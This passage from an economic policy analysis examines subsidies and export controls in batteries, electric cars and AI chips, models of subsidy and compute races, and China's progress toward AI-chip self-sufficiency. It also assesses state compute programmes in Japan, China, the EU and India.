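Electric-car subsidies offer more direct evidence that one country's spending can help others. Between 2013 and 2020, American buyer subsidies of $13.1 billion brought $16.5 billion in additional benefits worldwide, according to SCCEI's summary of the study by Barwick and colleagues. The United States and Canada received 49 per cent of the benefits, and Japan and South Korea 28 per cent. (SCCEI attributes the subsidies to the Inflation Reduction Act, but the data end two years before Congress passed it.)

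When an American rebate helped sell a car with a Japanese battery, the battery maker gained experience that also made batteries cheaper for cars in Europe, where governments were subsidising buyers too. An earlier draft, which EPIC summarises, found that subsidies in different countries reinforced one another in this way. European subsidies produced a net gain of $11.6 billion, most of it outside Europe.

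That is good for the world, but the government that pays gets only part of the benefit. A local-content rule keeps more of the benefit at home but slows foreign suppliers' learning, as China's battery whitelist did. Other governments have since adopted similar policies. Li, a co-author of the battery study, lists a 2022 American law that tied subsidies to local assembly and battery production, and policies that the EU and India adopted in 2024 to promote domestic production.

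### A divided market

Export controls block the learning that comes with buying foreign equipment. A Chinese factory that cannot buy ASML's best machines also misses what ASML learned from TSMC while improving them. In the example of the two chipmakers, the newcomer's costs are 37 per cent higher while the leader's barely change, which helps explain why a leading country might find controls attractive. However, the leader loses sales and therefore some of its own future learning. Controls also don't block other ways of learning, such as hiring foreign engineers.

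The chip data end in 2019 and the battery data in 2020, before the main American chip controls and most of the newer content rules. They cover a period when companies could usually choose foreign suppliers and customers. In a divided market, each side has to pay to rediscover some of what the other already knows, so estimates based on these data probably understate the waste in today's race.

*Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, an International Monetary Fund paper (Rotunno, Ruta and Verma, 2026), models something closer to a divided world. It estimates how subsidies changed between 2015 and 2023 in the ten largest subsidising economies and simulates the long-run effects on trade and income. In the model, an industry becomes more productive as it grows, but only in its own country. Foreign companies may be able to buy cheaper parts from it, but they don't gain its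 know-how.

In that model, subsidies hurt foreign producers in two ways. China's expansion in electronics takes customers from American companies, whose employment falls by 6 per cent, and the smaller American industry then becomes less productive. In the chip study, by contrast, foreign producers lose customers but learn from their rivals' output.

In the simulation, China's share of world exports in strategic sectors such as electronics and pharmaceuticals rose from 27 to 29 per cent, even with every country's subsidies in place. China's subsidies grew most in those sectors, while American and European support was greater in other sectors, relative to their size. Real wages rose on average, but the subsidies cost more than workers gained, so the world as a whole became worse off. After adding recent tariffs between the United States and China, Rotunno and colleagues estimate that the world's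 real income fell by 0.3 per cent.

That is a small loss, but the subsidy estimates exclude tax breaks and cheap loans, which are a large part of total subsidies. The calculation also leaves out the value of a secure supply.

### Products that gain from having more users

Some products become more useful as more people use them. Electric car owners benefit when others buy electric cars, because companies then build more charging stations. AI chips may have a similar advantage, since programmers write more software for widely used chips. Buyers ignore this benefit to others, so they buy too little, and a subsidy can correct the shortfall.

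Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, ask whether rival subsidies to such products could benefit both countries. Their model has one company in a home country and one in a foreign country, and both sell only to home customers. The two governments set their policies at the same time. Each subsidises its own company's research, and the home government can also tax or subsidise imports. The companies then choose how much to produce and how much research to do. The price of each product is:

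price = basic demand + quality − (1 − b) × own sales − m × rival's sales

The parameter b is the strength of the network effect. If b is 0.5, extra sales lower the price only half as much as they would without the effect. The other parameter, m, measures how closely the products compete. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if customers want to use them together.

When the products compete moderately (m = 0.25), the home country gains from the subsidy race and the foreign country loses, however strong the network effect is. Their combined result is positive only when the network effect is near the model's maximum. When the products hardly compete (m = 0.01), both countries gain once the network effect is strong enough, because each company's extra sales do little harm to the other. Both can also gain if customers use the products together. Subsidies for better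 products do more good than subsidies for cheaper production because quality raises demand directly.

The cases in which both countries gain don't fit AI chips well. American and Chinese AI chips do much the same work, so they are likely to be fairly close substitutes. In Hashimzade and Sun's model, both countries gain from trade in substitutes only if the home government subsidises imports, which is the opposite of a local-content rule. Hashimzade and Sun also chose their numbers to illustrate what is possible, not to match a real industry, and their model covers a single period in which neither government cares about security.

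### When being ahead is the prize

In a military or AI race, a government may count a rival's gain as its own loss. Even a mild version of this concern changes the Boeing and Airbus example. Suppose Europe has promised its subsidy and America counts a tenth of any European gain as an American loss, and a tenth of any European loss as an American gain. If America stays out, Europe gains 100, which America counts as a loss of 10. If America matches the subsidy, it loses 5 but counts Europe's loss as a gain of 0.5, for a total of −4.5. America now prefers to match, and would still do so if it counted only a twentieth of Europe's gain as a loss.

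Compute races can go further, because the prize may depend on each side's share of the total. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each government's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If each spends 25, each has an even chance and an expected gain of 50 − 25 = 25. If each spent 5, the chances would be the same and both would be 20 better off. But if only one government cut its spending from 25 to 15, its chance would fall to 37.5 per cent and its expected gain to 22.5.

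Each government's decision makes sense on its own, but most of their spending offsets the other's. An agreement to spend less would help both, but each would have to trust the other to keep it. The same problem can arise when governments only want to protect themselves. Rotunno and colleagues cite work on a "fragmentation doom loop", in which countries' efforts to escape foreign influence divide the world economy more than is good for any of them.

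How closely a real race follows this arithmetic depends on what compute can do. If more compute adds little military advantage beyond some point, a government can stop once it has enough. If the first country to reach some capability would keep its lead, the prize is larger and a government can justify spending more.

Even when the subsidies leave the two countries' relative positions unchanged, they can increase total compute. In the example, the two governments spend 50 instead of 10, which would buy five times as many chips at a constant price. The actual increase would be smaller while memory and other parts are scarce, because some of the money would only raise their prices.

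Those chips can do other work, so the spending is not all waste. If every 10 spent on the race also brought 6 in ordinary benefits, such as cheaper software or faster research, the cost of the race would fall from 50 to 20. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price users pay for a given level of performance on AI tests has already fallen very quickly. Better algorithms account for part of this fall, so we can't credit all of it to cheaper chips, let alone to subsidies.

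The benefits also depend on who can use the compute. A foreign household that buys a solar panel below cost gains from the Chinese subsidy, and a foreign company could gain in the same way from cheap AI services. Neither gains from a data centre reserved for military use.

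## How close can subsidies bring China to self-sufficiency in AI chips?

China could make nearly all the AI chips it buys and still fall further behind in the race to add computing power, because a self-sufficiency rate measures only domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market. Chinese companies now supply most of that market, but the chips that Huawei, the largest of them, makes in 2026 will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

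### Who supplies the Chinese market

Nvidia was still China's largest supplier of AI chips in 2025, shipping 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million that the country bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei shipped 812,000 and other Chinese companies together shipped about as many, which gave Chinese suppliers 41 per cent of the market.

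In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese companies would have 79 per cent of the market for AI servers that year, including 23 per cent from chips that internet companies design for themselves (Deng, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, 2026). By August it was forecasting 90 per cent. It put their 2025 share at 66 per cent, so estimates differ on whether Chinese companies passed half of the market in 2025 or 2026.

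Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion by 2030, with domestic companies supplying 86 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Their sales would grow by about 29 per cent a year, from $21 billion in 2026 to about $58 billion in 2030. If TrendForce is right about 2026, the forecast of 86 per cent is not ambitious.

A country can reach a high domestic share of chip sales without making more chips if it loses its foreign suppliers. If every foreign chip had disappeared from China in 2025, the domestic share would have jumped from 41 to 100 per cent, but buyers would have had 1.6 million chips instead of 4 million. Something similar is now happening. Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, and in May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its market share at zero. But Chinese production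 is growing too. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI processors to rise by more than 83 per cent in 2026.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips. To compare them, it converts both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing speed. (The H100 first shipped in 2022.)

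Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 = 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 = 23 million H100-equivalents

Nvidia makes about four times as many AI chips as Huawei, and each is on average nearly seven times as fast, so the combined computing power of Huawei's chips is 3.8 per cent of that of Nvidia's. Even on the estimates most favourable to Huawei, it is only 6 per cent.

The table divides Huawei's production by type of chip. The last column is a calculation from Epoch AI's figures.

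| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory provide more than 40 per cent of the total. A teardown of the 910C also found processor dies from TSMC. Market-share figures can therefore count a chip as Chinese even when foreign companies made its most important parts.

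The comparison leaves out other Chinese companies, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese AI computing output. Including the others would raise the figure to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. China's share of world output is smaller than that, because Google and other foreign companies also design AI chips.

H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical top speed. Nvidia's advantage is probably larger in practice, because its software keeps the chips busier. But memory speed matters more than processor speed for some work, such as generating answers, which requires the chip to read the model from memory repeatedly. Huawei's chips do better on memory speed, although they are still far behind in total.

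### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it makes now. Nvidia's output would rise to nearly 100 million by then, so Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's would fall to about 1 per cent.

The projection for 2030, which Epoch AI describes as a rough scenario, is much more favourable to China. If Chinese memory makers expanded enormously and devoted 30 per cent of their capacity to HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is still only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

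In September 2026, Huawei moved the planned release of its Ascend 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than the schedule in TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The change matters most for comparisons of single chips. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Because the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950, Nvidia's chip would instead be about nine times as fast.

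The earlier date does less to raise total output, because memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. A 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is enough for three of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But a 960DT is only as fast as two 950DTs, so switching to it would produce a third less computing power from the same memory.

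Another new chip, the 960PR, could make more difference. Its memory has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests that Huawei will again use a cheaper type of memory that is easier to get. The 2028 projection excludes such chips. If Huawei made 3 million 960PRs that year, they would add about 3 million H100-equivalents and bring its output to roughly 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

The new schedule hardly changes the 2030 scenario. Epoch AI had to guess the Ascend 980's speed, and Huawei has since published the chip's specifications. AI chips can work faster with less precise numbers, and with 4-bit numbers the 980 will be 75 per cent faster than the guess. But H100-equivalents are normally calculated using 8-bit performance, and at that precision it will be about 10 per cent slower than the guess implies.

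### Catching a moving target

The time Huawei needs to catch up depends on how much faster than Nvidia it grows:

years to parity = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(growth ratio)

Here s is Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, and the growth ratio is Huawei's yearly growth factor divided by Nvidia's. Suppose, for illustration, that Huawei's output grows fourfold each year and Nvidia's grows 2.5-fold. The growth ratio is then 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. If s starts at 3.8 per cent, Huawei's output matches Nvidia's after ln(1 ÷ 0.038) ÷ ln(1.6), or about seven years.

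Seven years of fourfold growth would multiply Huawei's output about 16,000 times, which is hard to imagine for any factory-made product. Even in the generous scenario for 2030, Huawei's output only roughly doubles each year. Nvidia's should also roughly double each year between 2026 and 2028. If Nvidia kept up that pace until 2030, Huawei would still make only about 3 or 4 per cent as much as Nvidia.

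China may not need to match Nvidia's output, however. At the illustrative growth rates, Huawei would reach a quarter of that output in four years. Whether that is enough depends on what China wants the chips for.

### Memory

Each input to an AI chip has few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Advanced lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Each input is a small fraction of a finished product's cost, so a higher price does little harm, but a missing input can stop production. A subsidy that only makes chips cheaper does not remove that risk.

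HBM is the most urgent shortage, even though it has the lowest score of the three. US export controls have barred sales of some advanced types of HBM to China since December 2024, and Chinese companies now pay several times the normal price for memory from unofficial channels. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

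CXMT is China's main hope for making its own advanced memory chips. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company had begun making small quantities of one advanced type, HBM3E. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) reports that in late October CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. But only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

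At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips. Subsidies can pay for the extra wafers while engineers improve the yield. The cost includes lost sales, because CXMT could use the same wafers for ordinary memory, which is now extremely profitable.

With enough money, China can also buy most of the machines that bond memory layers together. US controls cover some of the equipment that etches tiny vertical holes through the layers and the machines that fill them with metal. The controls make it harder for CXMT to improve yields and stack more layers, though they don't ban everything it needs.

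Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT will raise the capacity it devotes to HBM from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Nvidia's supply of usable HBM would fall from 73 times what Huawei's Chinese suppliers could provide in 2026 to about 11 times by 2028. These estimates may be too optimistic about 2026, because they assume that China will make enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend chips that year. In late November, Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. Huawei says it has its own HBM but has not said who makes it.

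Smuggling could not fill the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Process node and yield

SMIC makes most of Huawei's processors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030, because both companies are improving.

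Huawei can partly compensate with larger dies, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, then:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Suppose 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. With the same density of defects, the yield would be 35 per cent for a 400-square-millimetre die, roughly the size of those in the Ascend 950, and only 18 per cent for a 665-square-millimetre die, roughly the size of those in the older 910C. The 70 per cent is an assumption, but the comparison shows why Huawei chose smaller dies when it came to rely more on SMIC.

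Subsidies can pay for more factories and for the extra wafers that low yields require, but they cannot pay TSMC to make the chips instead, because export controls forbid it. Huawei still got about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024.

### Lithography

SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The wavelength of DUV light is too long to print these patterns in one pass, so SMIC uses several. Each extra pass takes time and may introduce an error. Subsidies can pay for more passes, but the method gets slower and more error-prone as the features shrink.

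China has started to make its own advanced DUV machines. They are moving toward limited commercial use, according to Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). China makes about five a year, while ASML makes 130, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Huawei funds several of the suppliers and presses SMIC to use their tools, which gives the suppliers experience in a real factory. But the most advanced machine has lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026).

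EUV is much further away. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). As of August, the Chinese prototype had not made any chips. A Shanghai start-up has since shown a 15-watt EUV light source with 90 per cent Chinese components. Mass production is still three to five years off, and the company has to improve the source's power and long-term stability (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026).

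That would mean 2029 to 2031 for the light source, which is only one part of an EUV machine. Chipmakers would then have to learn to use the machine. Epoch AI does not expect China's own advanced lithography to help its chipmakers until after 2030, and the recent announcements give little reason to doubt that.

### Packaging and software

Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in 2028, about four times as fast as the Ascend 950. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more or larger dies into each package. One defective part can ruin a package, and the loss grows as packages get bigger.

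Subsidies can help China more in packaging than in lithography. Packaging is almost as concentrated on Akimitsu's measure, but Chinese companies have packaged simpler chips for decades and can still import many of the tools for advanced packaging. The Dutch toolmaker Besi made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year.

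Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects this to reach Ascend chips in 2030, about two years after Nvidia stacks much denser layers. Stacking can also lower yields, because every die in a stack has to work. If 35 per cent of dies work and the factory stacks them without testing, only about 12 per cent (0.35 × 0.35) of two-layer stacks will have two good dies. Testing the dies first avoids much of this waste, but not every stacking method allows it.

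Software determines how much of a chip's speed developers can use, and Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It also trained its later V4 model on Nvidia chips, but uses Huawei's to run the model for customers.

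Money can help a great deal with software, because developing it doesn't require machines that China must get from abroad. In 2025 Huawei promised to open the code of CANN, the software for programming its AI chips, and to give developers 30,000 circuit boards a year. The chips also need users who find and report faults, and export controls bring Huawei more of them by cutting off access to foreign chips.

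Good software and fast networks also let Huawei connect thousands of chips into one system, which a developer can use for a single job. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst, argues that this kind of engineering is narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. It can make each chip more useful, but Huawei still has to make every chip in an 8,192-chip cluster, so better clusters do not remove its production limit.

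### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

The US government has licensed sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China, but Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, according to a *Financial Times* report that Tom's Hardware summarises. US rules require the H200s sold to China to stay there. Companies can't obey both governments, so shipments have stalled. Beijing has also added Chinese AI chips to an approved list for official purchases and drafted a $295 billion plan for data centres in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese.

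The pressure gives chipmakers assured customers, so CXMT and SMIC can build factories with less fear that Nvidia will return and take the market. Developers who have to use Ascend chips will also improve the chips' software.

AI developers bear the cost of Beijing's rules. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $1 billion buys about 25,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips or 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. The Nvidia chips would be 3.4 times as fast in total but have the same total memory bandwidth, so Huawei's chips are a much worse buy for training models than for some of the work of running them. This comparison overstates the cost of Beijing's rules, because US controls block direct sales of the B300 anyway. The rules mainly keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200.

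Huawei also has more demand than it can currently meet. It has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for China, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. When factories are already full, forcing more companies to buy Chinese chips mostly raises prices and makes buyers wait longer. The policy would help more later, if supply catches up and customers become reluctant to buy Chinese chips.

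### Do export controls help Huawei?

Some people in the industry think US controls speed up the switch to Chinese chips that they are meant to prevent. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said in 2025 that, because of the controls, the company had to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. A year later he said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Nvidia's Huang warns that AI models around the world could end up running best on non-American hardware.

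Both men have a commercial interest in the argument. Huawei wants customers to believe it can replace Nvidia, and Nvidia wants permission to sell in China. But there is good evidence for part of the argument. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers that subsidies alone had not won, and have done the same for Chinese chip designers.

China can switch to Chinese chips faster without gaining computing power. If Chinese companies increased their total 2025 shipments by 83 per cent, they would ship about 3 million chips in 2026, a million fewer than the whole market received in 2025. The comparison is rough because some foreign chips still arrive and chips vary in speed, but it suggests that the controls raised Chinese companies' market share partly by making the market smaller than it would have been.

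The effect of subsidies also depends on what the United States withholds. A ban on finished Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, but controls on high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines stop it from making enough chips to serve them. Selling Nvidia's H200s to China now would probably take few sales from Huawei, which already sells all it can make. If Chinese factories could meet most of the demand by 2030, the same sales would hurt Huawei more.

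Chinese experts do not credit export controls alone for China's progress in chips. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) quotes the economist Liu Gang, who attributes the progress to long-term research, investment funds and local government support, but says that advanced manufacturing still lags. Many of the same subsidies would have continued without the controls, but nobody can observe how far Chinese chipmakers would have got in that case, so the long-run effect of the controls is uncertain.

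### How AI chips compare with earlier drives

In its earlier successes, China could buy foreign technology and had customers for a second-best product. AI chips clearly have such customers, because companies that cannot get Nvidia chips will pay for slower ones, which can run models even when they are poor for training. But only some of the technology is for sale. China can buy most packaging tools, but not EUV machines or the best HBM.

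China's battery whitelist worked partly because Chinese battery makers were fairly close behind their rivals when the whitelist began. Huawei is three to four years behind in AI chips, which improve much faster than batteries did. A guaranteed market can help Huawei learn, but Nvidia and its suppliers are learning from far more production.

China has many AI chip designers, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, but they all rely on a few Chinese factories for advanced processors and memory. If the government subsidises more designers, they will mostly bid against one another for the same parts. Subsidising memory factories, packaging and their equipment suppliers would increase the total supply of chips more.

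Of the shortages China faces, subsidies are most likely to ease the one in HBM. HBM is a fairly standard product, buyers badly need it, and CXMT has already learned to make ordinary memory well. As the supply improves, slower processors will account for more of Huawei's disadvantage. Epoch AI's estimates imply that in 2028 they will hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory. Better packaging can partly compensate for slower processors, but making much denser ones would require lithography machines that no company will sell to China and that Chinese companies have not yet learned to make.

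## Can state money produce frontier AI?

A country can have frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, without its own chip industry, because its companies can import chips or rent them abroad. A government can help these companies by paying for chips, data centres, computing time or the models themselves, and each kind of support has a different precedent.

| What the state pays for | Who does this now | Closest precedent |
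|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip factories | China, the United States, Japan | Earlier chip programmes |
| Data centres | Chinese cities, Gulf states | Solar factories in Chinese cities |
| Computing time | The EU, India, Chinese cities | Rebates for electric-car buyers |
| Models | India, the United Arab Emirates | Japan's Fifth Generation project |

A government can fill a data centre with imported chips, much as Chinese cities helped solar companies fill factories with imported machines. The main danger is overcapacity, because other governments can do the same just as quickly. A subsidy for computing time, like a rebate on an electric car, has no effect until somebody uses the product. To fund a model's development, officials have to judge which research will work.

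### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's industry ministry, MITI, set out to overtake the American computer industry with machines that could reason. Watkins writes in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* that the machines were supposed to find out what a user wanted and then do it. The project cost 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) over ten years, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

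MITI bet on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. For example, given a list of people's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find anyone's grandparents. The project's research institute, ICOT, built special machines with about 1,000 processors to draw many conclusions at once.

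ICOT's parallel computers worked. *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes a theorem-proving program whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. But ICOT's main software ran only on ICOT's machines, and by the end of the project other companies had started to sell general-purpose parallel computers. A committee set up by MITI praised the research but thought companies could not turn it into products within a few years. The government gave the software away, and ICOT spent two more years adapting it to ordinary computers on a budget of 1.3 billion yen a year, down from 7.2 billion in fiscal 1991.

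Warren argues in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that nobody can plan ten years of basic research tightly in advance, and he thinks the fixed milestones kept ICOT from changing direction. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes a more flexible process, in which the planners divided the work into three stages and settled the details of each stage at the end of the one before. Both accounts can be right, because ICOT could revise its plans at each stage and still stay committed to logic programming and specialized machines.

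MITI's earlier VLSI project had succeeded with joint research on finer circuits, which every chipmaker already knew it would need. In 1982, however, nobody knew which approach to AI would work. The Fifth Generation project's planners were right that AI would need many processors working together, but today's leading models learn from huge amounts of data instead of following rules written by programmers.

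The project still had some benefits. It trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a 1992 *New York Times* report that Watkins reproduces. It also alarmed other countries enough that Britain and a group of American companies started their own research programmes.

### China's data centres and private companies

China has not made a single national bet of this kind. DiPippo and colleagues find that Beijing prefers state-owned companies in capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries but leaves fast-moving fields such as AI mainly to private ones. Beijing steers these private companies with incentives, official designations, small state shareholdings and political oversight.

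DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, but state investors have backed some of its rivals. In March 2025, funds linked to Hangzhou and other cities put more than 1 billion yuan into the AI company Zhipu. Such investors may not be ideal for research. DiPippo and colleagues criticise local funds for short time horizons and for rules that tie their investments to their own territory.

Local governments were less cautious with data centres. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported Chinese estimates that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Many of the centres were in remote provinces with cheap power but slow connections to customers. Inexperienced investors had also built centres for training models just as demand moved towards running them. The monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

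By late 2026 China was short of good AI chips. Cities that had built data centres in the wrong places or with the wrong equipment could still have idle centres, because an old chip in a remote province is a poor substitute for a new one near Shanghai. Beijing's draft plan for $295 billion of new data centres could repeat the mistake, especially if local officials again get credit for construction.

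### When a compute subsidy pays off

Some Chinese cities subsidise computing time instead, often through vouchers. The city of Beijing sets aside 100 million yuan a year to cover up to 30 per cent of companies' computing costs, and Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan to cover up to 50 per cent, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). These sums cannot pay for frontier training. The paper cites an estimate of over $100 million to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, while Beijing's yearly subsidy budget is about $14 million.

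Vouchers are more useful to companies that adapt existing models, and Qian and colleagues study this case. In their model, one company provides an AI model and two competing companies fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. They then sell it to customers in a field such as law. If V is the amount of data that each of them uses, then:

product quality = quality of the original model + V

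provider's computing cost = c_F × V²

firm's data-preparation cost = c_V × V²

Each extra batch of data costs more than the last because V, the amount of data, is squared. The government pays a share of the provider's computing cost, so the provider charges less for fine-tuning. The firms then use more data, and customers get a better product.

Qian and colleagues call the subsidy cost-effective if customers gain more than the government spends. This is possible only when the combined cost of computing and data preparation, c_F + 2c_V, is below a threshold. Above it, firms improve their products too little even with the subsidy. The subsidy rate also matters, because a very high rate encourages firms to use a lot of extra data for small improvements.

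A simplified case shows both effects. Suppose the two firms serve separate customers, and c_F and c_V are both 0.3. If the government pays 10 per cent of the computing cost, customers gain 1.06 for every 1 it spends. If it pays 30 per cent, they gain only 0.94. If computing is three times as expensive (c_F = 0.9), customers gain only 0.69 for every 1 spent on the 10 per cent subsidy.

These numbers are only illustrative, so they cannot show whether Shenzhen's 50 per cent is too high. The test also leaves out the companies' profits, which a subsidy can raise, so a subsidy that fails it may still be worthwhile. But the model assumes the provider can always buy more computing power. Where chips are scarce, as in China, part of the subsidy may only raise rents.

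### Europe's gigafactories

The EU wants to buy computing time on a much larger scale. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes for another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The chips will still come from the United States (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

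According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU promises to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of its computing equipment. The participating countries must at least match this. If the equipment cost €4 billion and the EU promised the maximum, the operator could count on public orders of at least €1.36 billion. The operator has to raise the construction money itself, so the public should lose little if a gigafactory never opens.

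However, the EU has committed only €1 billion of its own money, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. It has not chosen any winners. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but the EU has moved the deadline to February 2027 for one of the tender's two parts so that governments can finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The gigafactories should begin operating within 18 months of selection, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Some may therefore not open until late 2028.

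For now, Europe has 19 smaller "AI factories", some still in preparation. The call requires each gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factory, which suggests that the latter has roughly 25,000 to 33,000. Europe's best-known model company, Mistral, is private and runs its own large data centre near Paris. McNeil reports that Mistral has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

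European demand may be too small to use all the gigafactories' capacity. Open Future notes that the rules let the gigafactories sign up global technology companies as major customers, and that the services these companies provide may be exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions. Europe could therefore end up subsidising data centres for the American companies it wants to depend on less. Electricity is another problem, because it can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China.

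### India's unused GPUs

India's government started sooner and has already had trouble finding users. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion). Private data-centre companies bid to supply GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, and the government subsidises the rent for start-ups and researchers. By March 2026 companies had signed up 38,231 GPUs, at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, according to IANS (2026).

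The number of GPUs running may be lower. Companies had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by mid-2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Spending has also been slow. The mission had received only 401 crore rupees by February 2026, less than 4 per cent of its budget, according to veda.ng (2026), a personal website that cites a parliamentary answer.

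In October 2026 a senior official admitted that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by July. That would keep the mission's 38,231 GPUs busy for about ten days. The companies that supply them can rent the unused capacity to other customers, and the government now plans to encourage them to offer it worldwide.

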